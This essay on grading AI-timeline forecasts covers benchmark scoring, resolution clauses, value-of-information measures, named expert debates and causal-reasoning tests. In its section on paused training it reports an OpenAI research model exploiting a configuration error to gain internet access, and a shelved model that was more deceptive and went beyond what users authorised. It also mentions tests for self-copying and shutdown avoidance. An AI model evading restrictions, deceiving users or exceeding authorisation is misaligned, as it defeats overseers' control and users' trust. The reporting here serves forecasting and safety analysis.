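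XLANG Lab treats the binary score as the main one. That seems right for a dispute about whether AI can take over people's work, since an employer can't do much with an expense claim that is 95% complete. The partial score shows early progress better. No model in XLANG Lab's length comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, so on those tasks the binary score can't distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing.

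Two people who agree on the rule may still run different tests. XLANG Lab allowed 500 steps per task, and Claude Opus 4.8's binary score rose from 18.5 to 20.6 when it could issue several actions in one step. Some tasks include a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this role, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a Qwen model and also gave its agent a command line. *RSIAgent* covers only 82 of the 108 tasks and counts one whose setup failed as a zero. The software around a model can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day with two different harnesses.

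TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) listed a score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on "OSWorld 2.1", taken from Anthropic's own table, without stating the scoring rule. If the scoring is binary, counting only finished tasks, the best score has more than quadrupled since June. If it gives partial credit, the best score has risen by a factor of 1.6, and the share of finished tasks could be anything up to 89.3%. Both comparisons are doubtful because the benchmark version changed.

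### Paused training and shelved releases

A forecast limited to models on public sale depends on what companies decide to release as well as on what their models can do.

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone grading a forecast in mid-October would probably have assumed that training was still paused.

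OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that this decision was separate from the training pause, and that the model handled complex jobs better than GPT-6 Astra. With the release dropped, customers could not buy the improved model.

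A forecast that OpenAI would release "GPT-6.1" by the end of October literally came true, because OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A forecast that named the flagship, Astra, failed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), so a forecast that a better Astra would be on sale would have failed with a deadline of 31 October but come true with one of 30 November. It can also be unclear whether a model counts as on sale. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that pass its checks.

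A missed deadline may be only weak evidence that an ability doesn't exist. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some company will have a model with a given ability by the deadline and, if so, a 75% chance that it will have released the model by then. The forecaster should then put the chance of a released model at 60%. If the deadline passes without one, the forecaster loses points, but the chance that a company has such a model only falls from 80% to 50% (0.20/0.40).

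### Forecasts that assume full speed

Some forecasters deal with this by leaving out what regulators and company boards might decide. Lifland and colleagues state their dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which lets them estimate how hard the technical problem is on its own. If an alarming forecast then contributes to a pause, the pause doesn't make the forecast look wrong.

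But nobody can observe whether development went as fast as it could have. Every company holds something back, for safety or to save money, so a forecaster who misses the date can always say that this slowed development. Taken literally, the forecast can never be scored, because its condition is never met. On a looser reading, only a substantial delay counts, and OpenAI's September pause of less than two weeks hardly excuses missing a date by a year.

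Discarding forecasts whenever a pause happens also biases the record. OpenAI stopped training because a model had found a way around its restrictions, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that matters more as agents become more capable. If companies tend to pause when progress is fast, discarding those forecasts removes some of the best evidence for short timelines, and the remaining scores would favour forecasters who expected slow progress.

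A forecast's condition is checkable if it names events that anyone can see, such as a public announcement by one of the three leading companies that it has stopped training its best models for more than 60 days. The forecaster can then give one probability for the outcome if there is such a pause and another if there isn't. If the chance of no pause is 80%, and the outcome has a 70% chance without a pause and a 20% chance with one, the unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. A grader can always score the 60%, and can also score the 70% if there was no pause or the 20% if there was one.

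### Whether the evidence supports a date

Even with sound tests and no pauses, a forecaster has to turn a series of scores into a date. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that the public evidence is often too thin for this. He had set out to forecast AI milestones himself and concluded that he could not do so from the data without strong extra assumptions. His preprint audits the data as of 12 August 2026, covering 12 benchmark versions and 62 AI systems. Of these systems, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

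Some forecasts relate a model's ability to the computation used to train it, then estimate when companies will be able to afford enough. This requires measures of ability and training computation for the same models, and Costa has both for only seven. He measures ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. He has time horizons for 26 systems, all closed. He has training computation for all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 closed ones, none of them from 2026.

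Combining results from two versions of a test can also distort a trend. METR has revised its time-horizon test, and seven systems in Costa's sample took both versions. If the new version had multiplied every result by the same factor, a line relating the two sets of results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. Costa finds a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a horizon that doubles every 7 months on the old test doubles every 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. The interval nearly includes 1, and seven systems are too few to reliably detect a distortion smaller than about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 31 systems.

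Costa's last complaint is that most of the evidence comes from METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample, or 73%. Errors in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations. The share is probably somewhat inflated, since Costa records METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and 52 is exactly two results for each of the 26 systems. Counting one METR result per system would give 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose the systems himself, partly for the analysis that failed, and says his percentages describe only that sample.

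People who extrapolate trends have some answers. A forecast that plots scores against release dates doesn't need the missing computation figures, and Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful. Lifland and colleagues tried three ways of anchoring their model, including one based on time horizons and another on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates for an automated coder, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. They also compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with events and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year, so forecasts over a year or so can evidently be graded.

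The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo and colleagues fed all three into the same model. Despite that agreement, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration surprised them. In the discussion of their April update, they had already said that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be significantly better than the time-horizon trend.

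Costa's objections therefore apply to some forecasts more than others. Forecasting next year's score on a fixed version of one test does not depend on training computation or on a link between versions, and the trend may be a good guide. Forecasting a date for AGI requires linking scores across a series of test versions, then assuming what score would amount to AGI. Costa's findings give good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates for AGI reached this way.

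### Clauses to write in advance

Costa wants forecasters to state the exact test and version, the settings, the data behind the trend and how much the sources depend on one another. He also wants them to decide in advance how they will check the forecast against past results. The clauses below apply much of this to one forecast: "Before 1 July 2027, an AI agent will fully complete at least 80% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0."

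| What could go wrong | Clause |
|---|---|
| The owner changes the test | Only the release of 24 June 2026 counts. Results on OSWorld 2.1 or later versions do not. |
| Some tasks are faulty | The grader removes any task that a published audit shows to reject correct work or accept wrong work, and recalculates. An audit by a company with a model in the test needs outside confirmation. If more than 20% of tasks go, the question is void. |
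| The model has seen the answers | The evaluator also runs 50 new, unpublished tasks of the same kind. If the agent scores more than 15 points lower on them, their result decides. |
| The agent looks up the answers | The agent can reach only the model and the websites that the task provides. |
| Two scoring rules exist | The binary score decides, over all remaining tasks. The evaluator reruns a task whose setup fails. |
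| Settings differ | The agent may use the screen and a command line, for at most 500 steps per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user. |
| A company withholds the model | Models that only approved customers can buy count. Internal models count if an outside evaluator has tested them by the deadline. |
| Training stops | If one of the three companies with the highest scores announces a pause of more than 60 days, the deadline moves back by the length of the pause, up to 180 days. The forecaster gives a second probability for the original date. |
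| All the evidence comes from one source | An evaluator independent of the developer runs the test, and a second one repeats it if the score is within 5 points of 80%. |

The numbers in these clauses are judgement calls, and a stricter limit isn't always better. If losing 5% of tasks voided the question, a handful of errors would prevent the other 95% from settling the forecast. If the question never became void, a dozen tasks might end up settling it.

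## Choosing questions that separate short timelines from long ones

Even a forecast with a sound test and an agreed judge may do little to settle the dispute about timelines. If people on both sides expect an agent to finish 80% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 by July 2027, nobody has much reason to change their mind when one does. To learn about timelines, forecasters need questions on which the two sides' probabilities differ.

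### How far an answer should move someone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that short timelines are right. They are watching a question that has a 70% chance of a yes if short timelines are right and a 30% chance if long ones are. Bayes' rule gives the probability they should hold after each answer:

P(short | yes) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 50%

P(short | no) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 16%

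The likelihood ratio gives the same results more quickly. The odds on short timelines start at 3 to 7. A yes is 70/30 times as probable under short timelines as under long ones, and multiplying the odds by that ratio makes them even. The table compares this question with one where the chance of a yes is 90% under short timelines and 80% under long ones.

| Chance of yes, short / long | Overall chance of yes | Short timelines after a yes | Short timelines after a no |
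|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 42% | 50% | 16% |
| 90% / 80% | 83% | 33% | 18% |

A no on the 90/80 question would be informative, but it has only a 17% chance. The answer will probably be yes, which would raise the probability of short timelines by less than three points. More generally, if someone gives short timelines a 30% probability and thinks an event is 90% likely, seeing the event can't raise that probability above 0.30/0.90, or 33%. A list of safe predictions that all come true is therefore poor evidence for short timelines.

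Several good questions together can provide strong evidence. Three yes answers on 70/30 questions would move the same person from 30% to 84% if the answers were independent under each view, but answers about AI seldom are.

People can also learn from a question without coming much closer to agreement. Suppose one person gives short timelines 80% and another gives them 10%, and both accept the 70/30 figures. A yes moves them to 90% and 21%, and a no moves them to 63% and 5%. The gap between them stays at about 70 points after a yes and shrinks to about 59 after a no.

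### Conditional trees

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to find good questions systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. Their results concern risk rather than timelines, but the method would work for any distant event, including the arrival of AGI.

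A conditional tree starts with the probability of the distant event and branches at earlier events that would change that probability. In the researchers' example, a person starts with a 10% chance of infection. Learning that they are vaccinated halves it to 5%, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviews began with events before 2030 and moved on to later dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones.

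The researchers rank questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their log score on the distant question. Let U be the distant event, c the earlier event, and p the person's current probability of U:

Value of information = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), p) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), p)

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Someone who is nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so the researchers divide by the most that any question could be worth to them, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove. If U is "short timelines are right" and p is 30%, the 70/30 question should remove about 11% of the uncertainty and the 90/80 question about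 1.3%.

Very few of the questions in the study were as good as the 70/30 one. These are some of the superforecasters' average ratings:

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections or housing | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
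| A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity | Forecasting sites | 0.14% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). Forecasting sites attract people to questions that are interesting in themselves, and the answers may not help much in predicting anything further off.

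The rankings are fragile because they come from only eight superforecasters, so one strong opinion can lift a question to the top. On every question, at least one person expected to learn almost nothing. People also seem to be poor judges of what would change someone else's mind. The researchers asked colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well to guess which questions those experts would value, but the guesses were poor. One question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the early ranking later came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

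### Looking for questions with an opponent

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked them to find the questions that divided them. They worked together for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

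To find questions that would bring two people together, the researchers used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It uses KL divergence in both directions to express how far apart the two are, written D:

Value of discrimination = D now − [P(c) × D if c happens + P(not c) × D if it doesn't]

P(c) is a compromise between the two people's estimates. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they should expect to disagree more.

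One of the best questions for 2030 was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The answer could either alarm the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, or reassure the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair, it would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

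A worked example in the study shows why such figures stay low. Someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a particular event has a 20% chance of happening. The event would cut their estimate to 6.2%, while its absence would raise the estimate to 29.7%. Despite the large drop if the event happens, the formula for value of information gives only about 0.029 out of a possible 0.562, or 5%, because the event probably won't happen.

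The discussions barely changed the forecasts. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux in this study, but that result doesn't carry over to timelines. Both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They disagreed about whether such AI would be deadly, and more capable models gave them little evidence about that. People who disagree about when AI will reach that level should learn much more from capabilities, if they can find some on which their near-term forecasts differ.

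### Why such questions are scarce

Near-term events often can't separate short timelines from long ones. In a 2025 prediction recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, the forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote that he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, though he disagreed with it. He did not expect America's economy to grow by more than 15% in any year to 2029, or the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half. These forecasts are easy to check, but until close to 2029 most events will be about as probable on his view as on that of *AI 2027*. People with short and long timelines have also forecast benchmark scores about equally well.

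People can agree about next year and still reach very different conclusions about 2035, because they disagree about what happens when a trend reaches human level or when AI starts to do most AI research. Questions about events before that point tend to separate the two sides poorly, as the 90/80 question does. Questions about later events separate them well, but the answers may come too late to help anyone prepare. Interviewers in the conditional-trees study found that experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. Questions about such events will usually resolve to "no" and change people's forecasts only slightly.

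Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in a long online exchange in late 2021. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the world could look almost normal until AI suddenly transformed it. Christiano, who had led research on AI safety at OpenAI, expected fast but continuous growth, with large and visible economic effects before the transformation was complete. He offered to bet on almost anything, suggesting subjects such as whether measurable trends would break, where AI profits would come from and how quickly spending would grow. Yudkowsky answered that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight lines, and that he had little interest in the quantities Christiano was expert in. They compared guesses about machine translation and romantic chatbots but found no clear difference.

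Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%, and Christiano put it at less than 8%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

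The result was at least twice as probable on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two equally good forecasters of AI should now be at least 67% sure, from this question alone, that Yudkowsky was the better one. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been at least 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, which is too small to matter much. Both men thought gold unlikely, so the result also suggests that both underestimated progress in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about their main disagreement, because an AI that wins gold after several years of steady improvement fits Christiano's picture of continuous growth. He could have given the event 30% without changing that picture.

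### A dialogue without a decisive test

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, debate timelines. They agree on more facts than their conclusions suggest. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself quickly and without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thought AGI within ten years was far from certain and that people who work on AI risk were neglecting plans that need more time.

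Benson-Tilsen argues that the usual case for short timelines omits a step. AI systems keep succeeding at new kinds of tasks, so people infer that they will soon succeed at truly novel and creative ones, and he asks what justifies that inference. He thinks a strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn and think, and that evolution found them through an enormous search while human researchers have found only a few. He also distinguishes between copying an idea and arriving at it oneself. A child mostly works out for itself what a chair is and then attaches the word, whereas a language model, in his view, mostly gets its ideas from text that people have written.

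Demski began by observing that each GPT model had written at a higher school level than the last, and argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from human writing, which makes a stop near human level quite likely. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

He then gave a better one. Companies had already got past the limits of imitation twice. Training on people's ratings, which produced ChatGPT in 2022, lets a model improve until people can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. Training on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models of 2024, removes the need for human judgement on those problems. He expected more such changes over the following four years.

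An observer of an earlier debate between them had compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski can answer each named shortcoming but should expect others that nobody has named. Demski replied that researchers who improve AI can fail and try again as often as they like. He added that AI doesn't have to match people at everything, because if it becomes good enough at AI research, it can help fix its remaining faults.

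Demski agreed that current models did poorly on novel tasks, needed far more data than people and failed to combine their knowledge in the ways a person who knew the same things would. He accepted that timelines would be longer if these weaknesses persisted, but he doubted that they would, partly because researchers in the BabyLM Challenge competition had trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a person encounters.

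Readers have asked Benson-Tilsen to name one thing that language models won't be able to do. He has resisted, partly because he cares about understanding rather than any single behaviour that usually accompanies it. A model that draws an analogy may or may not understand what it is comparing. A short script could print thousands of mathematical definitions, a few of them probably new and useful, without understanding any of them.

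He also expects people to meet any criterion on a technicality. He has said he would be surprised by a model that matched current ones after training on 300 times less data. But someone could train a small model on the internal signals of a large one, claim to have used very little data, and accuse him of changing the criterion when he objected.

The right test is also hard to define in advance. He once suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to use the idea from a few examples. When a reader questioned this, he looked into the history and decided the proposal was confused. People had worked on angular momentum long before they had the mathematics that textbooks now use to define it, so it was unclear what else the researchers would have to delete.

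In the 2021 exchange, Christiano had objected to this kind of reticence. He argued that if someone's view of AGI gives the same near-term forecasts as everyone else's, they can't point to the next five years and say that the world went the way they expected. An event that two views make equally probable has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any number of such events leaves the odds between the views unchanged.

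Christiano is right about credit, but a ratio of 1 doesn't count against a view either. Benson-Tilsen's arguments about evolution and learning are as good or bad as they were before, and readers have to judge them without evidence from events. He also can't count disappointing benchmark results in his favor, because if high scores aren't evidence of understanding, low scores aren't evidence that it is missing.

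Vagueness also hurts a forecaster's score more than agreement does. Suppose Demski gives an event a 70% chance and Benson-Tilsen declines to give one. A grader who treats that as 50% will give Demski a ratio of 1.4 if the event happens and Benson-Tilsen a ratio of 1.67 if it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen is then scored on a forecast he didn't choose, which is probably worse than one he could have made deliberately.

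Benson-Tilsen's objections make a decisive test hard to write, but a useful one is easier. A written rule can exclude training on another model's outputs or internal signals. A named mathematician can judge whether a concept is interesting, as in the bet that Daniel Litt will decide. The experts in the conditional-trees study often joined conditions with "and", which lets several weak signs combine into a stronger one. Benson-Tilsen has said he would worry if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needs them. Adding a specific field, a deadline, a panel and a probability would turn that description into a forecast.

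Demski's position also needs dated predictions, because if researchers can always try again, no single failure before 2029 counts against it. Two of his claims can be given dates. He expects AI to speed up AI research even while it remains weak elsewhere, so he should have predicted evidence like METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become 1.9 times as fast. Benson-Tilsen could accept that estimate and keep his main claim, because it doesn't show whether models form their own ideas, but he would have to be less confident that the claim matters for timelines. Demski also expects models to need less data. He and Benson-Tilsen might disagree about whether, by the end of 2028, a model trained without help from larger models, on no more language than a person encounters by adulthood, will match GPT-4.

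### The planning tests of 2024

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from June 2024, argued that if language models can't reason in general, meaning carefully, step by step and in new situations, AGI needs at least one more breakthrough and short timelines are less plausible. If they can, forecasts that extend straight lines on graphs become much more credible. The evidence against the models came from three kinds of problem: rearranging blocks, scheduling trips and meetings, and the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark, which reasonably smart people find easy. Larger models did a little better at rearranging blocks, but almost all of that improvement vanished when testers disguised the words.

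Two of the author's forecasts concerned tests that outsiders could check. He gave a 75% chance that language models would keep improving at the blocks and ARC problems as they grew, and a 60% chance that the next generation would reach 85% on ARC with the help of Python and a simple loop. He also gave a 65% chance that the current approach would eventually do original AI research, but warned that this forecast was too vague to score.

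Four months later he added a note at the top to say that OpenAI's o1-preview had done much better on the blocks problems, including the disguised ones, and that this should move people significantly towards believing that language models can reason in general. He had named the tests in advance and changed his mind in public when the results went against the sceptics, which few people on either side of the timelines debate have done.

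Both tests have since stopped separating models from people. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves about as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems with scrambled names as the best classical planner. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmark, has verified scores on the original puzzles of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. The scheduling test was never sound. A reader showed that one of its meeting problems couldn't be solved with the information given, and that a 14-day trip included stays adding up to 16 days. The author then marked the test as unreliable.

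The episode also shows that a named crux can be less decisive than it looked, because the post did not say which training methods counted. The model that passed, o1-preview, came from the new training on checkable problems that Demski describes. A sceptic could say that the missing breakthrough had arrived, and an optimist that the usual progress had continued. Both would be right about the model, and they would still disagree about whether the next obstacle will be overcome as quickly.

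It was also unclear whether a failure would have meant long timelines. One reader replied that if language models lack some crucial ingredient, a smaller system that has it might overtake them, which makes dates less certain but not necessarily later. Another expected language models to help find a better design, which would then become AGI. To either reader, continued failure on the blocks problems would have been weak evidence of long timelines.

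### What a quiet 2027 or 2028 would show

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post addressed to people who expect AI to end in disaster, suggests that they seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as in 2025. Its author admitted he could not define "basically" precisely. Many commenters objected to the date. One said that most people with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Another expected language models to stall before 2028 but still expected dangerous AI around 2035, so a quiet 2028 would fit that forecast.

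How much a quiet year should change our confidence in short timelines depends on which forecast it tests. A year is quiet here if it ends with no company having a superhuman AI researcher. We can compare two versions of short timelines with a long view that gives a 2% chance that some company will have one by the end of 2027 and a 4% chance by the end of 2028. Each comparison starts with a 30% probability that the short view is right, and all the probabilities are illustrative.

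| Short view | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 | Short view after a quiet 2027 | Short view after a quiet 2028 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone likely in 2027 | 60% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Milestone around 2031 | 15% | 30% | 27% | 24% |

A quiet 2027 would halve the probability of a view like the one AI Futures published in November 2026, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. It would barely change the probability of a view that puts the milestone around 2031. Critics who then say in January 2028 that short timelines have failed would be right about only some forecasters.

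Barnett expects events to resemble *AI 2027* until about 2029, so if AI research did not speed up in 2027, that would count against his forecast as well as the one he disputes. If 2027 and 2028 are as eventful as in the scenario, that would not weaken his view, and the American growth and employment figures for 2029 would be the better test.

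## Testing whether models understand cause and effect

Sceptics doubt that more scale will give models certain abilities, including causal understanding. Some optimists think models that act in the world will learn about causes from the results of their actions. Researchers can test both expectations on models already on sale.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) writes them as follows:

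- Observing, P(y | x), is the probability of y among the cases where we see x. How often do patients who had treatment A recover?
- Intervening, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if someone sets x. How many patients would recover if doctors gave all of them treatment A?
- Imagining otherwise, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, when in fact x′ and y′ happened. Would a patient who had treatment B and did not recover have recovered with A?

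Observing and intervening can give opposite answers. In 1986 British doctors published results for 700 kidney-stone patients who had either open surgery (treatment A) or removal of the stone through a small puncture (treatment B).

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

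B did better overall, yet A did better for small stones and also for large ones. Most patients who had A had large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of treatment and the result. Pearl's adjustment formula removes its influence:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here z is stone size, and P(z) is its frequency among all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones.

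P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83%

P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 78%

So A is the better treatment, provided that stone size is the only thing that affected both the choice of treatment and the result. The formula also requires that the treatment does not change z. Suppose instead that the doctors had chosen treatments by tossing a coin, and that the rows of the table showed the size of the fragments left an hour after treatment. Leaving smaller fragments would then be part of B's effect, so the overall figures would be the right ones and B would be better. The numbers are the same in both cases, so we need to know what causes what to choose the right calculation.

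Even a perfect trial can't answer a counterfactual question such as what share of the patients whom treatment B fails would have been cured by treatment A. If A cures 93.1% of patients with small stones and B cures 86.7%, then at least 6.4% of all these patients would be cured by A but not by B. That is 48% of the 13.3% whom B fails, so the true share is between 48% and 100%. Experiments on groups of patients can't narrow this range without further assumptions about how the treatments work.

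The kidney-stone case is in many textbooks, so a model can get it right by remembering that treatment A is better or that it should adjust for stone size. A fair test would change the numbers and replace the treatments with, say, two fertilisers. It would also sometimes change the role of the third variable, because otherwise a model that has learned to always adjust would pass. In *Caliper* (2026), changing the words in causal questions while keeping their structure lowered the accuracy of five small open-weight models on intervention questions by an average of 7.6 percentage points, to 51–59%, where guessing gets 50%.

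### The claim about text and the reply

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states the sceptical position that a system modelling only statistical associations can't reliably answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Sceptics add that a model trained on text can repeat that smoking causes cancer because people discovered this and wrote it down, but that it has only correlations to rely on when nobody has written down the answer. According to the paper, models still had this limitation in early 2026, though they had improved at familiar kinds of intervention questions.

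One reply is that text also describes experiments and how people reason about them, so a model could learn the method as well as the results. A better reply is that current models don't learn only from text. When a coding agent changes one line of a program and a failing test then passes, it has intervened on a variable and observed the effect. An agent trained on millions of such attempts has a lot of interventional data.

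Having such data doesn't mean a model can collect the right data, though. An agent that changes five lines of code at once learns little about any of them. If the reply is right, models that can run experiments should choose informative ones and find causes that nobody has told them about.

### What high scores on causal questions are worth

The first large tests did not let models run experiments. CLadder, from 2023, has about 10,000 questions. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, computes the answer to a question at one of Pearl's three levels, and then puts the problem into everyday language. Corr2Cause, also from 2023, is a large set of judgements about causal direction, according to *CausalT5k* (2026). A model reads which variables are correlated and decides whether a causal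 claim follows. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, C is not the cause of both.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions to models from several years. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% when it could reason before answering. A 2023 forecast that models would stay near chance on CLadder would have been badly wrong.

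Clarke and colleagues think the scores are a poor measure of causal reasoning, because the program that writes the questions leaves patterns in them. In many questions about a treatment's effect, comparing the first two probabilities in the text gives the right answer. In one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not". The researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on surface features such as the length of the question and whether certain phrases appear. It got 86.8% of the answers right, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning.

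They also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph, without which the formal problem has no unique answer, lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even without some or all of the probabilities, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's score from 100% to about 0%.

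Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Comparing two probabilities is the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment and the result. A model can often guess a missing graph from the story, or from which probabilities the question lists. GPT-5.5's score also rose from 81.4% to 94.7% when it reasoned first, and reasoning shouldn't help that much if the model is applying a memorised shortcut.

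Clarke and colleagues also report that models score at chance on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. But those models had to answer in one word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly the same score, and the random forest got 79.1%. That pattern suggests a fault in the setup at least as much as a lack of reasoning. Still, a high score on CLadder can't show that a model reasons about causes, because a classifier that plainly doesn't reason about them can get nearly 87%.

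### Puzzles that people have also tried

Tests in which the model chooses its own experiments avoid much of this trouble. The tester can use a new hidden causal structure with meaningless names each time, then check both the model's answer and the steps that led to it.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. The player has four objects and must find out which ones matter, and whether any one of those is enough to light the machine or all of them are needed. Players choose which combinations to test and when to stop. There are 32 possible explanations and each test has only two outcomes, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than about five tests.

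| Player | Fully correct, "any" rule | Fully correct, "all" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

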